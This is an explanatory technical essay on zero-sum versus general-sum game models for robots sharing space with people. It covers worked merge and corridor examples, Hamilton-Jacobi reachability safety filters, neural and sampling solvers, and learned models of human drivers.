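# Zero-sum and general-sum game models of human-robot interaction: what each guarantees and when each fits

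## What does it mean to model a person and a robot as players in a game?

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Engineers apply it to robots that share space with people, such as self-driving cars or drones above a factory floor, because these robots need some assumption about what a nearby person will do in order to choose a safe or useful movement. Engineers traditionally make that assumption in one of two ways. In the *worst-case model*, the robot plans as if the person will choose whichever permitted action is worst for the robot's objective, usually its safety, which makes the interaction a zero-sum game. In the *general-sum model*, the person has an objective that partly agrees and partly conflicts with the robot's, and the robot plans around the response that this objective predicts. The choice of model affects what a designer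 can promise about safety and how readily a self-driving car merges into a busy lane.

### A merge, written as a game

A robot car is coming down a slip road, and a human driver is already in the lane it has to join. If neither changes speed, they will reach the merge point at the same time.

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the scene at one instant. Bajcsy, in *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, a set of lecture slides, uses four for a car (two for position, one each for velocity and heading), so two cars need eight. The *actions* are what each driver can do at that instant: steer, brake or accelerate, within limits. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and both actions into the next state. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a rule of this form, here in simpler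 letters:

x′ = f(x, r, h)

where x is the state now, x′ the state a moment later, r the robot's action and h the human's. Both actions sit inside the same f, so the robot cannot work out from its own action alone whether a gap will still be there.

An *objective* is a score that a player adds up over the whole encounter. A designer writes the robot's objective, which Fisac and colleagues say may include fuel, comfort, courtesy, time and safety. The driver's objective isn't written down, so researchers have to assume it or learn it from recorded driving. A *strategy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, for example "brake if the car in front is less than a length away". Unlike a fixed list of actions, a strategy lets the driver react to what the robot has just done. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, calls reactive strategies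 "of the essence" in problems of pursuit.

A real merge involves many small actions, but a model in which the robot and the human each make a single choice, to yield or to go, keeps much of the same logic. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the robot's listed first and the human's second.

| | Human yields | Human goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Robot goes** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

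If the person and the robot both yield, each loses a little time to hesitation. If only one yields, the other goes first and gets its best outcome. If both go, they crash.

The merging example in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) gives payoffs for only one vehicle. These are enough to rank the outcomes for that vehicle, but we would also need the other driver's payoffs to tell whether the game is zero-sum or general-sum.

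### Kinds of game, and ways to solve them

A game is *zero-sum* if the two players' payoffs add to zero in every cell, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a *general-sum* game the payoffs can be anything, so the players' interests can agree in some cells and conflict in others, as they do in the merge. In a *shared-objective* game both players have the same payoff in every cell.

Planning is much easier when the person and the robot share an objective. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, explains that the robot can then compute a single best plan for both, as if it also controlled the person's actions. People depart from this plan almost at once, so the robot has to keep replanning. In an online experiment, 234 participants solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar, and the teams finished significantly faster when the robot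 replanned after each target the person reached than when it kept to its original plan. A shared objective is hard to justify as an assumption on the road, because other drivers have their own destinations.

Four more terms describe how players choose.

A player's *best response* is the action that best serves its own objective, given what the other player does. If the human yields, the robot's best response is to go (3 rather than 2). If the human goes, its best response is to yield (1 rather than −10).

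A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing theirs alone. The merge has two in plain actions, one where the robot goes and the human yields and one where they swap roles, and nothing in the table picks between them. (It also has one in random choices, where each side goes with probability 1/12.)

In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits first and a follower responds. If the robot leads, it chooses to go, and the human's best response is to yield, which gives the robot a payoff of 3. If the human leads, the robot gets 1.

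The *maximin value* is the best result a player can guarantee whatever the other player does. The robot could get −10 if it goes but will get at least 1 if it yields, so its maximin value is 1.

Much of the disagreement over which model to use concerns the difference between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 3. A robot that relies on the driver's self-interest can get 3, but it gets −10 if the driver fails to yield, whereas a robot that assumes nothing about the driver's motives gets at least 1.

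The word "Stackelberg" often causes confusion because it specifies only the order of moves, and both zero-sum and general-sum models use it. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), the autonomous car leads and a self-interested driver follows, which avoids an endless loop of each side predicting the other's prediction. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, also have the robot commit first, but their follower picks the response that is worst for the robot.

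### What the zero-sum version leaves out

To put the merge into the worst-case model, keep the robot's numbers and give the human their negatives.

| | Human yields | Human goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot yields** | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| **Robot goes** | 3, −3 | −10, 10 |

The human now does better by going, whatever the robot does, and the robot's best response is to yield. The robot gets 1, the same as its maximin value in the original table. That value is unchanged because it depends only on the robot's payoffs, which are the same as before.

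In the original table, though, the human loses 10 in a crash, whereas here a crash is their best outcome. The rest of the table is less distorted than it looks. In the three cells without a crash, the original payoffs always add up to 4, so one driver gains what the other loses, and a zero-sum game accurately describes their conflict over time. (Adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't change their choices.) The drivers' only shared interest is in avoiding the cell where both go. The constant total of 4 is specific to these numbers, but most traffic probably does combine conflict over time with agreement about crashes.

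Designers often narrow the robot's objective to safety alone. In Bajcsy's version, the robot's payoff is the closest it ever comes to a collision, and a calculation called reachability analysis gives the solution. The game then no longer accounts for who gets through first, so the modelled driver's only goal is to cause a crash.

### Predicting a person who ignores the robot

Many planners don't use a game. Fisac and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most of the literature used a "pipeline" approach, in which one module forecasts the paths of nearby cars and passes them to the planner as moving obstacles. The planner assumes that the robot's actions can't change those paths. This *human-in-isolation* model turns the merge back into a one-player decision.

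Suppose the forecast gives a probability q that the driver goes. With the payoffs in the table, yielding is worth 2 − q to the robot on average and going is worth 3 − 13q, so the robot should go only if q is below 1/12, or about 8 percent. Now suppose (these figures are made up) that the driver goes 30 percent of the time when the robot hangs back, but only 2 percent of the time when the robot moves in. A planner that treats the 30 percent as fixed will yield at every merge. If it instead accounts for the driver's response, it will go, because going is worth 2.74 on average and yielding is worth 1.7.

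*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the same contrast with a lane change. The autonomous car merges behind a human driver if it treats the driver as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead if it anticipates that the driver will brake.

It is less clear how bad the isolation model is for safety. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, grant that it is physically safe but object that the resulting behaviour is defensive and opaque. Fisac and colleagues say that it can be unsafe in some cases as well as too cautious. Their safety concern seems right in principle. A driver may speed up to close a gap because the robot has started to take it, and a forecast that leaves the robot out cannot include that reaction. Both game models include it, but in the general-sum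 model the person reacts in their own interest, while in the worst-case model they react in whichever permitted way harms the robot most.

### Missiles and merges

The worst-case model grew out of military research. Rufus Isaacs was a mathematician at the RAND Corporation from 1948 to 1954, when it worked largely on problems for the US Air Force. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, early discussions there kept proposing and discarding steering rules for a missile because the target aircraft might be able to counter each one. Isaacs concluded that finding the best pursuit also required considering the best evasion. His 1951 report *Games of Pursuit* includes the problem now known as the homicidal chauffeur, in which a fast but clumsy car tries to run down a slow but nimble pedestrian in an empty parking lot. Bernhard writes that the field largely ignored this work until Isaacs published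 a book in 1965. The theory divides starting positions into those where the pursuer can force a capture and those where the evader can always escape. Robot safety analysis keeps this division but treats the robot as the evader.

General-sum models of driving are much newer, dating from the mid-2010s. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues modelled the human driver as a planner with their own reward, and had the robot car choose its actions by predicting how the driver would respond. This produced behaviour that nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at an intersection so that the human would go first. Two years later, Fisac and colleagues objected that the driver in this model is a pure follower, who takes the robot's plan as fixed and never tries to influence it. They instead modelled the interaction as a game lasting several seconds in which the driver and the car can influence each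 other.

### Hostile people, or a way to cover every action

In Isaacs's game, the driver wants to hit the pedestrian. Engineers who apply the same mathematics to robots usually don't mean that either player wants a collision, but the two interpretations are easy to confuse because the equations are identical.

As a belief about people, the zero-sum assumption means that the person is hostile. That can be roughly true in a contest such as autonomous racing, which Lin and Tian note can be a zero-sum game, depending on the format. It is plainly false for ordinary road users. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) argues that a robot could not guarantee safety around a truly adversarial driver, or would at least have to keep a very large distance.

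A designer can assume an adversarial human without claiming anything about people's motives. Let J(r, h) be the robot's score when it follows plan r and the human does h. If the lowest score over all permitted h is acceptable, then so is the score for any particular permitted h. The adversary is just a way of finding that lowest score. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) states that protection against an optimal adversary is also protection against every less capable one. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, accordingly call the human adversary "virtual".

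*Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (2020) gives perhaps the most natural version of the adversarial model. Its robot car plans as if other drivers will act adversarially for a short initial period and then return to normal, cooperative driving. This is meant to account for momentarily distracted drivers, who can drift into the next lane just as malicious ones can. The adversary need not even be a person. *MADR* (2025), a paper on computing safe sets, uses one symbol for a "disturbance (or adversary)", and a disturbance might be a gust of wind.

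The only remaining assumption about people is the *action bound*, the set of human actions that the robot guards against, such as all accelerations up to a stated limit. Bajcsy and Fisac explain that in aircraft collision avoidance, the bound consists of limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Designers still have to set the bound even when much else is learned. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes existing methods in which the adversary's strategy comes from training but the range of disturbances it can use is prescribed. Because the guarantee depends on a driver's actions and not their intent, it covers a malicious driver who stays within the bound but not a friendly one who brakes harder than the bound allows.

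That people are not trying to hit the car is a good objection to believing they are adversaries, but not to treating them as adversaries only as a modeling device. The complaint that the robot keeps too much distance applies in both cases, because the robot keeps the same distance whatever its designer believes about people. Bajcsy's slides show the effect in a merge, where the robot aborts and swerves around a driver who was yielding to it.

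## How does the worst-case model work, and what exactly does it guarantee?

In the merge, the worst-case model selects the row of the robot's table whose lowest payoff is highest. The robot therefore yields, which guarantees it at least its maximin value of 1. The possible payoff of 3 doesn't affect this choice, and the robot would still yield if that payoff were 300.

A real encounter unfolds over many moments, and the robot needs an answer for every state it might be in. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a way to compute these answers. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, presents it as a verification method for guaranteeing the safety and performance of a system. The usual formulation, from Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin's *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (2005), repeats the merge-table calculation at every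 state, working backwards from the last moment.

### A robot that has to stop in time

In a hypothetical example, a robot and a person are moving towards each other along a corridor. The robot travels at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². The person walks at up to 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace. How large must the gap be when the robot begins to react for it to stop before they touch?

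The robot covers 0.1 m while reacting and another 0.25 m while braking. This takes 0.6 s, during which the person can cover 0.96 m. The safe gap is therefore 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.96 = 1.31 m. A designer who assumed the person would stand still would get 0.35 m.

Contact counts as a failure here only while the robot is moving, because no braking rule can stop a person from walking into a stationary robot.

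To write this as a game, leave out the reaction time for now. The state x consists of the gap g and the robot's speed v. The robot's action r is its braking, anywhere from −2 to 2 m/s² (a negative number means speeding up). The human's action h is their speed of approach, from −1.6 to 1.6 m/s, and this range is the action bound. The dynamics are:

dg/dt = −v − h

dv/dt = −r

The designer next chooses a *failure set*, the states that the robot must never enter, and describes it with a function ℓ(x) that is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. In the corridor example, ℓ is the gap. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two aircraft, whose failure set could be every state in which they are within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation that US regulators require.

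The *value function* V(x, t) is the smallest margin ℓ that will occur between time t and the end of the encounter, if the robot acts as well as possible and the person as badly as possible. By convention the encounter ends at time 0 and earlier times are negative. At the end there is nothing left to play, so V equals ℓ. One short step earlier, it is

V(x, now) = min{ ℓ(x), max over r of min over h of V(next state, next step) }

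The inner part is the merge table again, with the values of the possible next states as payoffs. The outer minimum covers the possibility that the worst moment is the present one. Mitchell and colleagues explain that without something like it, only the final instant would count, and the robot would be credited with avoiding a collision even if it drove through the person and out the other side before time ran out. They prevent this by letting the adversary freeze the system.

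As the time step shrinks to nothing, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Hu, Siu and Chen (2026), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, write it in this form (the letters here are those of the merge):

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, p), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

H(x, p) = max over r of min over h of p · f(x, r, h)

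Here p is the gradient of V, the list of rates at which V changes with each state variable. The product p · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The *Hamiltonian*, H, is that rate when the robot acts to maximize it and the person acts to minimize it.

Software usually has to solve this equation numerically, but the corridor is simple enough to do by hand. If the encounter lasts long enough for the robot to stop, the solution is

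V = g − v²/4 − 0.8v

which is the gap now, minus the robot's braking distance, minus what the person can walk while it brakes. To check it, take the gradient, p = (1, −v/2 − 0.8), and multiply by the dynamics:

p · f = −v − h + (v/2 + 0.8)r

The robot makes this largest by braking fully (r = 2), and the person makes it smallest by approaching at full speed (h = 1.6). Substituting these values gives −v − 1.6 + v + 1.6 = 0, so V stays constant, as the equation requires. If the person approaches more slowly or moves away while the robot brakes fully, V increases.

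The *unsafe set* is every state where V is zero or less. In the corridor, it includes every gap up to v²/4 + 0.8v, or 1.05 m at a speed of 1.0 m/s. The robot and the person close another 0.26 m during the 0.1 s reaction time, which gives the earlier total of 1.31 m. The set has a less obvious shape when vehicles can steer. For two aircraft, Mitchell and colleagues describe a region that extends many miles ahead of the aircraft but not far behind it, because the aircraft is always moving forward.

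When the robot is inside the unsafe set, a collision may still be avoided if the person slows down, but the robot cannot prevent one if the person takes the worst action that the action bound permits.

### Overriding the planner only at the edge

Designers usually use the value function as a safety filter, because a robot that followed it all the time would only maximise its distance from people. While V is above a threshold, the robot's ordinary planner chooses the actions. When V falls to the threshold, the filter substitutes the action that achieves the maximum in H. The corridor robot would continue at 1.0 m/s until the person was 1.31 m away, then brake as hard as it could, and return to its task if the person turned aside.

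Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, see this as a way to make learned planners usable, because nobody can certify such a planner by inspecting it. The filter either passes the planner's proposed action or replaces it with a safe one, so the planner doesn't need a safety proof. Hu and colleagues note that a planner heading for its goal and a filter turning it back can produce a deadlock or an oscillation, so they had the planner search for a path that avoids the unsafe set. For encounters with people, they also discard steps on which V falls too quickly, so the robot begins to give way before it reaches the edge of that set.

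Industrial robots use a simpler relative of this filter, called speed and separation monitoring. *Cobot Safety*, a guide from the vendor InMotion, describes a robot that adjusts its speed to its measured distance from a person and stops if that distance drops below a minimum. This mode of working used to have its own technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, its content is now in ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications and robot cells. The second edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) also has a clause on minimum distances for safeguards.

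The corridor example shows why it makes sense for the robot to adjust its speed as well as to stop. At 0.5 m/s it needs a gap of 0.67 m, about half of what it needs at full speed. If it slows down early, it can keep working with a person a metre away.

### Who sees whose move

In the formula for H, the maximum over r comes before the minimum over h, so the robot picks its action first and the person picks theirs knowing the robot's choice.

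In the merge, the robot gets 1 whoever commits first. If the robot commits first, 1 is the most it can guarantee itself. If an adversarial human commits first, they go, because the robot can then get at most 1, whereas it could get 3 if they yielded.

Now suppose the robot and a pedestrian meet head-on and each must move to one side of the corridor. The robot gets 1 if they pass each other and 0 if they collide. If the robot commits first, a hostile pedestrian steps to the same side and the robot gets 0. If the pedestrian commits first, the robot takes the other side and gets 1. Game theorists call 0 the *lower value* of this game and 1 the *upper value*. The robot can count on only the lower value unless it is sure to see the pedestrian's move first.

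These names are easy to mix up because they swap when the robot minimises a cost instead of maximising a score. Christie and Losey use a cost, so their upper value is the cautious figure, which assumes the robot commits first.

For games in continuous time, the two values are equal if the order of the moves makes no difference at any instant. This is *Isaacs's condition*, which requires the max-min of p · f to equal its min-max for every state x and gradient p. It holds whenever the dynamics are the sum of a part that depends on the robot's action and a part that depends on the human's, since each player can then optimise their own part without knowing the other's choice. The corridor dynamics have this form, and so do most encounters between separate bodies, because neither one's action changes the effect of the other's. The condition can fail if one action scales the effect of the other,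 for example if a person turns a dial that multiplies the robot's motor commands.

Mitchell and colleagues considered several assumptions about what the players know. The most realistic for the controllers they wanted to verify is *state feedback*, in which each player sees only the current state. Because this is hard to turn into an equation, they let the adversary also see the robot's current action, but not its future ones. This can only enlarge the unsafe set, so any error is on the cautious side. According to CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group, the extra knowledge matters only if the dynamics don't separate, and even then it has little effect on the unsafe set.

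Christie and Losey's adversary knows more than that. Their robot commits to a whole sequence of actions, and the human then picks the worst response to all of it. As formulated, their game is therefore stricter than the one behind the unsafe set, although their robot will revise its plan at the next time step. Mitchell and colleagues reject such an adversary for checking feedback controllers because it knows the future, which a real person doesn't. Christie and Losey attribute the gap between the upper and lower values to nonlinear dynamics and irregular costs, but committing to a whole plan can produce a gap by itself, as the two people-sized obstacles in the corridor show.

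### A theorem with conditions

The guarantee is a conditional theorem. Suppose that:

- the real system obeys the dynamics f;
- the person's actions always stay within the action bound;
- the robot knows the true state at every moment;
- V is the exact solution of the equation;
- the robot starts outside the unsafe set and, at its edge, always takes the action that the solution prescribes.

Then the robot will not enter the failure set during the time that the calculation covers, whatever the person does.

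The guarantee holds because, as the corridor calculation illustrated, the robot has an action at the edge of the unsafe set that keeps V from falling under any permitted h. The person therefore can't push the state across the edge, however likely each h is.

The guarantee lasts only as far ahead as the calculation looks, so a two-second horizon guarantees two seconds of safety. Hu and colleagues note that the unsafe set may stop growing as the horizon lengthens, and that the guarantee then has no time limit.

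The table below changes one assumption of the corridor example at a time.

| Assumption | Robot travels | Person travels | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stands still | 0.35 m | 0 m | 0.35 m |
| Original example | 0.35 m | 0.96 m | 1.31 m |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 0.35 m | 1.80 m | 2.15 m |
| Reaction takes 0.3 s | 0.55 m | 1.28 m | 1.83 m |
| Braking is only 1 m/s² | 0.60 m | 1.76 m | 2.36 m |

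If the filter uses 1.31 m and any of the last three rows describes the real situation, the guarantee no longer holds. Weak brakes are worse than a running person, mostly because they give the person more time to walk. A sensing error has a more direct effect. If the sensor reads 10 cm too long, the robot starts braking at a true gap of 1.21 m.

The starting condition can also fail. A robot that turns a corner and finds someone 0.8 m away is already in the unsafe set, even if the filter has worked correctly. It should still brake, and will probably avoid a collision, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. For the theorem to apply, the designer has to make the robot slow down before blind corners, which means treating an unseen person as part of the state.

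The guarantee also has a gap when more than one person is present. Hu and colleagues keep the calculation small by computing a single unsafe set for one robot and one person, then checking it against each person the robot detects. However, a robot might be able to avoid either of two people alone but have no manoeuvre that avoids both. To guarantee safety around both, the unsafe set would have to be computed with both people in the state.

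Designers can cover some of these errors by letting the adversary control more. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it can also set uncertain parameters of the model, such as the friction of a floor that might be slippery. The result is safe but may be too cautious, because the adversary can change the friction from one instant to the next, while a real floor's friction doesn't change that way.

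### The exponential cost of grids

The condition that V is exact is the hardest to satisfy. The standard software divides the state space into a grid and computes V at every grid point. With 51 points per dimension, a three-dimensional problem has about 133,000 points, and a four-dimensional one has about 6.8 million. The merge has eight dimensions, four for each car, and would need about 46 trillion. Describing one car's position relative to the other reduces the eight dimensions to five or so, depending on the model, but five dimensions still require about 345 million points.

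In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues reported that problems with up to three dimensions could be solved fast enough for interactive use, and that four or five dimensions were slow but feasible. Weekly and Bayen's solver, which runs on a graphics processor, shows roughly how much two decades of hardware have changed this. In one test, a pursuit between two vehicles described by three numbers, it finds the unsafe set in 8.9 milliseconds on a grid with 51 points per dimension. A four-dimensional pursuit takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per dimension and 0.22 seconds with 51. A robot could therefore recompute a small problem while moving, for example when the wind or its own dynamics change, instead of relying on a table computed beforehand. Weekly and Bayen note that computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and they recommend other methods above four.

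Even a grid gives an approximation. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that their numerical method, unlike some slower alternatives, could not guarantee that the computed unsafe set was at least as large as the true one. Numerical settings can also affect the result. In Weekly and Bayen's tests on the four-dimensional pursuit, their unsafe set was initially 7.1 to 7.5 percent smaller than that of an established solver. The two programs smoothed the solution and treated the edges of the grid differently, and once both used the same settings, the sets agreed to within 0.6 percent. The theorem doesn't address the choice of such settings. Hu and colleagues allow for a small positive threshold in place of zero, to cover numerical error, delays and flaws in the model.

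### Neural solvers and their error rates

A neural network can represent V without a grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train one on the step-by-step recursion, working backwards from the end of the encounter in short windows. They freeze each window after training and use it as the starting point for the window before it. In many robot models, each player's best action is nearly always at one of its limits, like full braking in the corridor, so the method can find the best and worst actions by comparing only the two extremes.

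Feng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with a 13-dimensional state, which had to fly through a gate within speed limits. The most important error for safety is a false-safe prediction, where the network assigns a positive value to a state from which the quadrotor then fails. They report a false-safe rate of 0.14 percent, against 1.95 percent for DeepReachMPC, an earlier neural solver, and 67.67 percent for a method based on reinforcement learning. On an abstract network problem, the rate was 2.3 percent with 40 dimensions and 2.1 percent with 80, about the same as DeepReachMPC's.

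These percentages can look too reassuring because they are shares of all the states that end in failure, and in the quadrotor test about 95 percent of states do, since gravity alone makes most random starts fail. Someone relying on the filter would want to know what share of the states it labels safe are actually unsafe. Calculated from the published figures, that share is roughly 3 or 4 percent for the new method and more than 90 percent for DeepReachMPC, even though DeepReachMPC's false-safe rate is below 2 percent. The false-safe rate can also make a method look worse than it is. In a test where two cars had to pass a stranded vehicle, the new method failed in only 286 of 100,000 runs, but its false-safe rate was 100 percent because every starting state was in fact safe and those 286 runs were the only failures.

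Feng and colleagues also give a statistical certificate, which is probably the better measure. It excludes the doubtful states near the edge of the learned safe set and bounds the failure rate among the rest. For the quadrotor, the certified region covers 3.65 percent of the state space, nearly all of the 3.73 percent that the network labels safe. At most 1 percent of states in this region lead to failure, with 99.99999999 percent confidence. The other two methods had no certifiable region. This is an impressive result for 13 dimensions, but the certificate allows failure from up to 1 percent of the certified states, while the theorem allows none.

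A filter with such errors can still be very useful. In simulated racing with small cars, a badly tuned controller had collision rates of 56 percent on familiar tracks and 48 percent on new ones. With Feng and colleagues' filter, it had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds. On a physical car, the filtered controller completed 10 laps without a collision, while the unfiltered one collided three times in its first lap. However, the obstacles were walls, so these tests provide little evidence about how the filter would perform around people.

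### Searching for the worst case by sampling

Christie and Losey's method, Monte Carlo linear-quadratic games, searches in real time for a good plan from the robot's current state only, instead of computing the unsafe set.

The method starts with a simplified game with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, which standard equations solve quickly. This game replaces the hard limit on human actions with a penalty on large ones, as H-infinity control does for disturbances. The solution gives a first guess at both players' actions, which a random search then improves using the real dynamics and cost. An inner loop makes small changes to the human's actions and keeps those that raise the robot's cost, while an outer loop changes the robot's actions and keeps those that lower it. Both loops occasionally accept a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck. A designer can also narrow the action bound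 by restricting the search to human paths near a predicted one.

With unlimited sampling, the search approaches the worst-case solution. For one favourable class of four-dimensional problems, planned ten steps ahead, Christie and Losey put the probability of ending within one unit of the optimal plan at close to 99 percent. In practice the robot has to stop searching and act, and if the inner loop stops before it has found the most harmful human response, the robot underestimates its worst-case cost and the plan looks safer than it is. Searches for an adversary's best move tend to err in this direction, while a grid may overestimate or underestimate the cost.

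The method was compared with two linear-quadratic approximations and, where possible, an exact solution, with results averaged over 100 simulations in each of three settings. In the simplest, a point moving on a plane, all the methods reached similar costs, as expected, because that problem is linear-quadratic. In a driving task, the method came closer to the exact solution than the approximations did and needed the least computing time, while the exact solution took more than an hour. The third task involved two robot arms, one standing in for a human, and had 26 dimensions. The method had a lower cost than both approximations, but an exact solution could not be computed for comparison.

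In the user study, 24 participants walked around a room collecting blocks for a Lego tower while a small drone circled the same room. Each participant spent five minutes with the new method and five with iLQ, the better of the two approximations. Christie and Losey counted a collision whenever the drone came within half a metre of the person. The new method led to significantly fewer collisions, and participants rated its drone as safer and more attentive. The drone also completed somewhat more circuits with the new method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so it did not seem to avoid collisions by making less progress.

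The paper calls the design between-subjects, although every participant used both methods, and its test results don't match their labels. For collisions, it reports F(2, 86) = 4.16 with p < 0.001, but that F value would give a p of about 0.02. The numbers are consistent if they are t statistics, in which case the main finding stands.

A larger limitation is that nobody in these experiments was trying to find the worst case. The simulated humans pursued their own goals with some random error, and the participants were building a tower. The results are good evidence that the method works well around ordinary people. But the experiments didn't test whether the robot would stay safe against the most harmful human actions within its bound, which is what the worst-case model is supposed to guarantee.

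## How does the general-sum model work, and what does it let a robot do?

In the original merge table, the human driver and the robot each lose 10 in a crash. The worst-case model ignores the driver's loss, but the general-sum model uses it to predict what the driver will do, which gives the robot reason to expect more than its maximin value of 1.

### Three equilibria and a commitment

In two of the merge's Nash equilibria, one player goes and the other yields, but the payoff table doesn't determine which of the two they will reach. If each player acts on the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they crash.

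In the third equilibrium, each side goes with probability 1/12. The robot is willing to choose at random only if going and yielding are worth the same to it, which is true when the human goes with that probability. The same holds for the human, because the table is symmetric. In 144 merges, on average, both would yield 121 times, exactly one would go 22 times, and both would go once. Each player's expected payoff is 23/12, or about 1.92, slightly less than if both always yielded.

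One crash in 144 merges is far too many, but the rate is that high because the table's crash penalty is mild. If the penalty for each player is C instead of 10, each goes with probability 1/(2 + C) and they crash with probability 1/(2 + C)². At C = 10,000, that is about one crash in a hundred million merges. Oddly, the robot's probability of going depends on the human's crash penalty and not on its own. Drivers probably don't choose this way.

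Commitment removes the ambiguity, because a driver who sees the robot commit to going does best by yielding, which gives the robot a payoff of 3. That payoff is only a prediction, because the driver must notice the commitment in time and must dislike crashing about as much as the table implies.

### Learning a driver's objective

A real driver's payoffs are unknown, so researchers usually estimate the driver's objective from recorded driving. The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which finds an objective that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well on a given objective.

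Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation that sets out much of the early work on influencing drivers, writes the driver's reward at each instant as a weighted sum:

r_H = w · φ(x, r, h)

Here φ is a list of features and w is a list of weights. The features describe how close the car is to the road's edge and to the middle of its lane, its speed relative to the limit, whether it points along the road, and how close it is to the robot car. The penalty for closeness to the robot extends further along the robot's direction of travel than to its sides, because driving five metres behind a car is worse than driving five metres beside it.

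A designer picks the features by hand and fits the weights to recorded driving. Sadigh assumes that the probability of a stretch of driving is proportional to exp(R_H), where R_H is its total reward, and chooses the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. For example, if a driver keeps braking to avoid passing close to other cars, the closeness feature gets a large weight.

The recordings came from one person in a driving simulator, among autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. They are weak evidence of how people drive in general, particularly because the other cars never reacted. People also find it hard to demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints. Sadigh's alternative for such cases is to show people two possible trajectories and ask which they prefer. An algorithm chooses the pairs so that each answer rules out as many candidate objectives as possible.

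### How reliably will the driver follow it?

The same exponential formula can predict what a driver will do next. In a *noisily rational* model, the probability that the driver takes action h is

P(h | x, r) ∝ exp(β · Q_H(x, r, h))

where Q_H is the score the driver can expect after taking h, and β is the rationality parameter. Costly mistakes are less likely than cheap ones, and how much less likely depends on β. The next table applies the formula to the merge, with a driver who sees the robot's move first.

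| β | Chance that the human goes when the robot goes | Robot's average if it goes | Robot's average if it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 3.00 | 1.27 |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 2.54 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 25% | −0.25 | 1.48 |
| 0 | 50% | −3.50 | 1.50 |

The robot should go if β is above roughly 0.18 and yield otherwise. A designer can therefore make the robot more cautious by lowering β, without assuming that anyone is hostile.

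A value of β means little without the scale of the payoffs, because doubling every payoff and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. Sadigh's formula for recorded driving has no separate β, since the overall size of the weights has the same effect. A larger worry is that the model assumes people are less likely to make worse mistakes. At β = 1, it puts the chance that a driver will go in front of a committed robot at about 1 in 60,000. That may be reasonable for someone who is paying attention, but a driver looking at a phone can make a serious mistake as easily as a minor one.

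### Solving the game while driving

The merge table has only four cells to check. A real plan is a sequence of steering and acceleration values, and the robot has to revise it continually. In Sadigh's version the robot leads and the human follows, so with r and h now standing for whole plans:

h*(r) = the plan h that maximises R_H(x, r, h)

r* = the plan r that maximises R_R(x, r, h*(r))

This is a *nested optimisation*, because the robot has to solve the driver's problem in order to score any one of its own plans. To improve a plan efficiently, it also needs to know how the driver's response will shift if the plan changes slightly. At the driver's best plan, the slope of R_H with respect to h is zero, and it must still be zero after the driver has adjusted to the robot's change. Differentiating that condition gives

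dh*/dr = −[∂²R_H/∂h²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂h∂r

As a made-up example, suppose a robot car travels at speed r and a human driver follows at speed h. The driver wants to drive at 30 m/s but also to match the robot's speed, so R_H = −(h − 30)² − (h − r)². The second derivative of R_H with respect to h is −4 and the mixed derivative with respect to h and r is 2, so dh*/dr = −2/(−4) = 1/2. If the robot slows by 1 m/s, the driver will slow by 0.5 m/s.

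The robot uses these slopes to improve its plan, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the new state. This method finds a plan that small changes can't improve, but it may not be the best plan overall.

Sadigh doesn't look for a Nash equilibrium because a full game in which neither side knows the other's objective is far too hard to compute, there may be several equilibria to choose from, and people don't solve games in everyday tasks. But the simplified model has to assume that the driver knows the robot's whole plan. Sadigh argues that the plan is short enough for a driver to extrapolate, but concedes that the model would work badly in adversarial scenarios.

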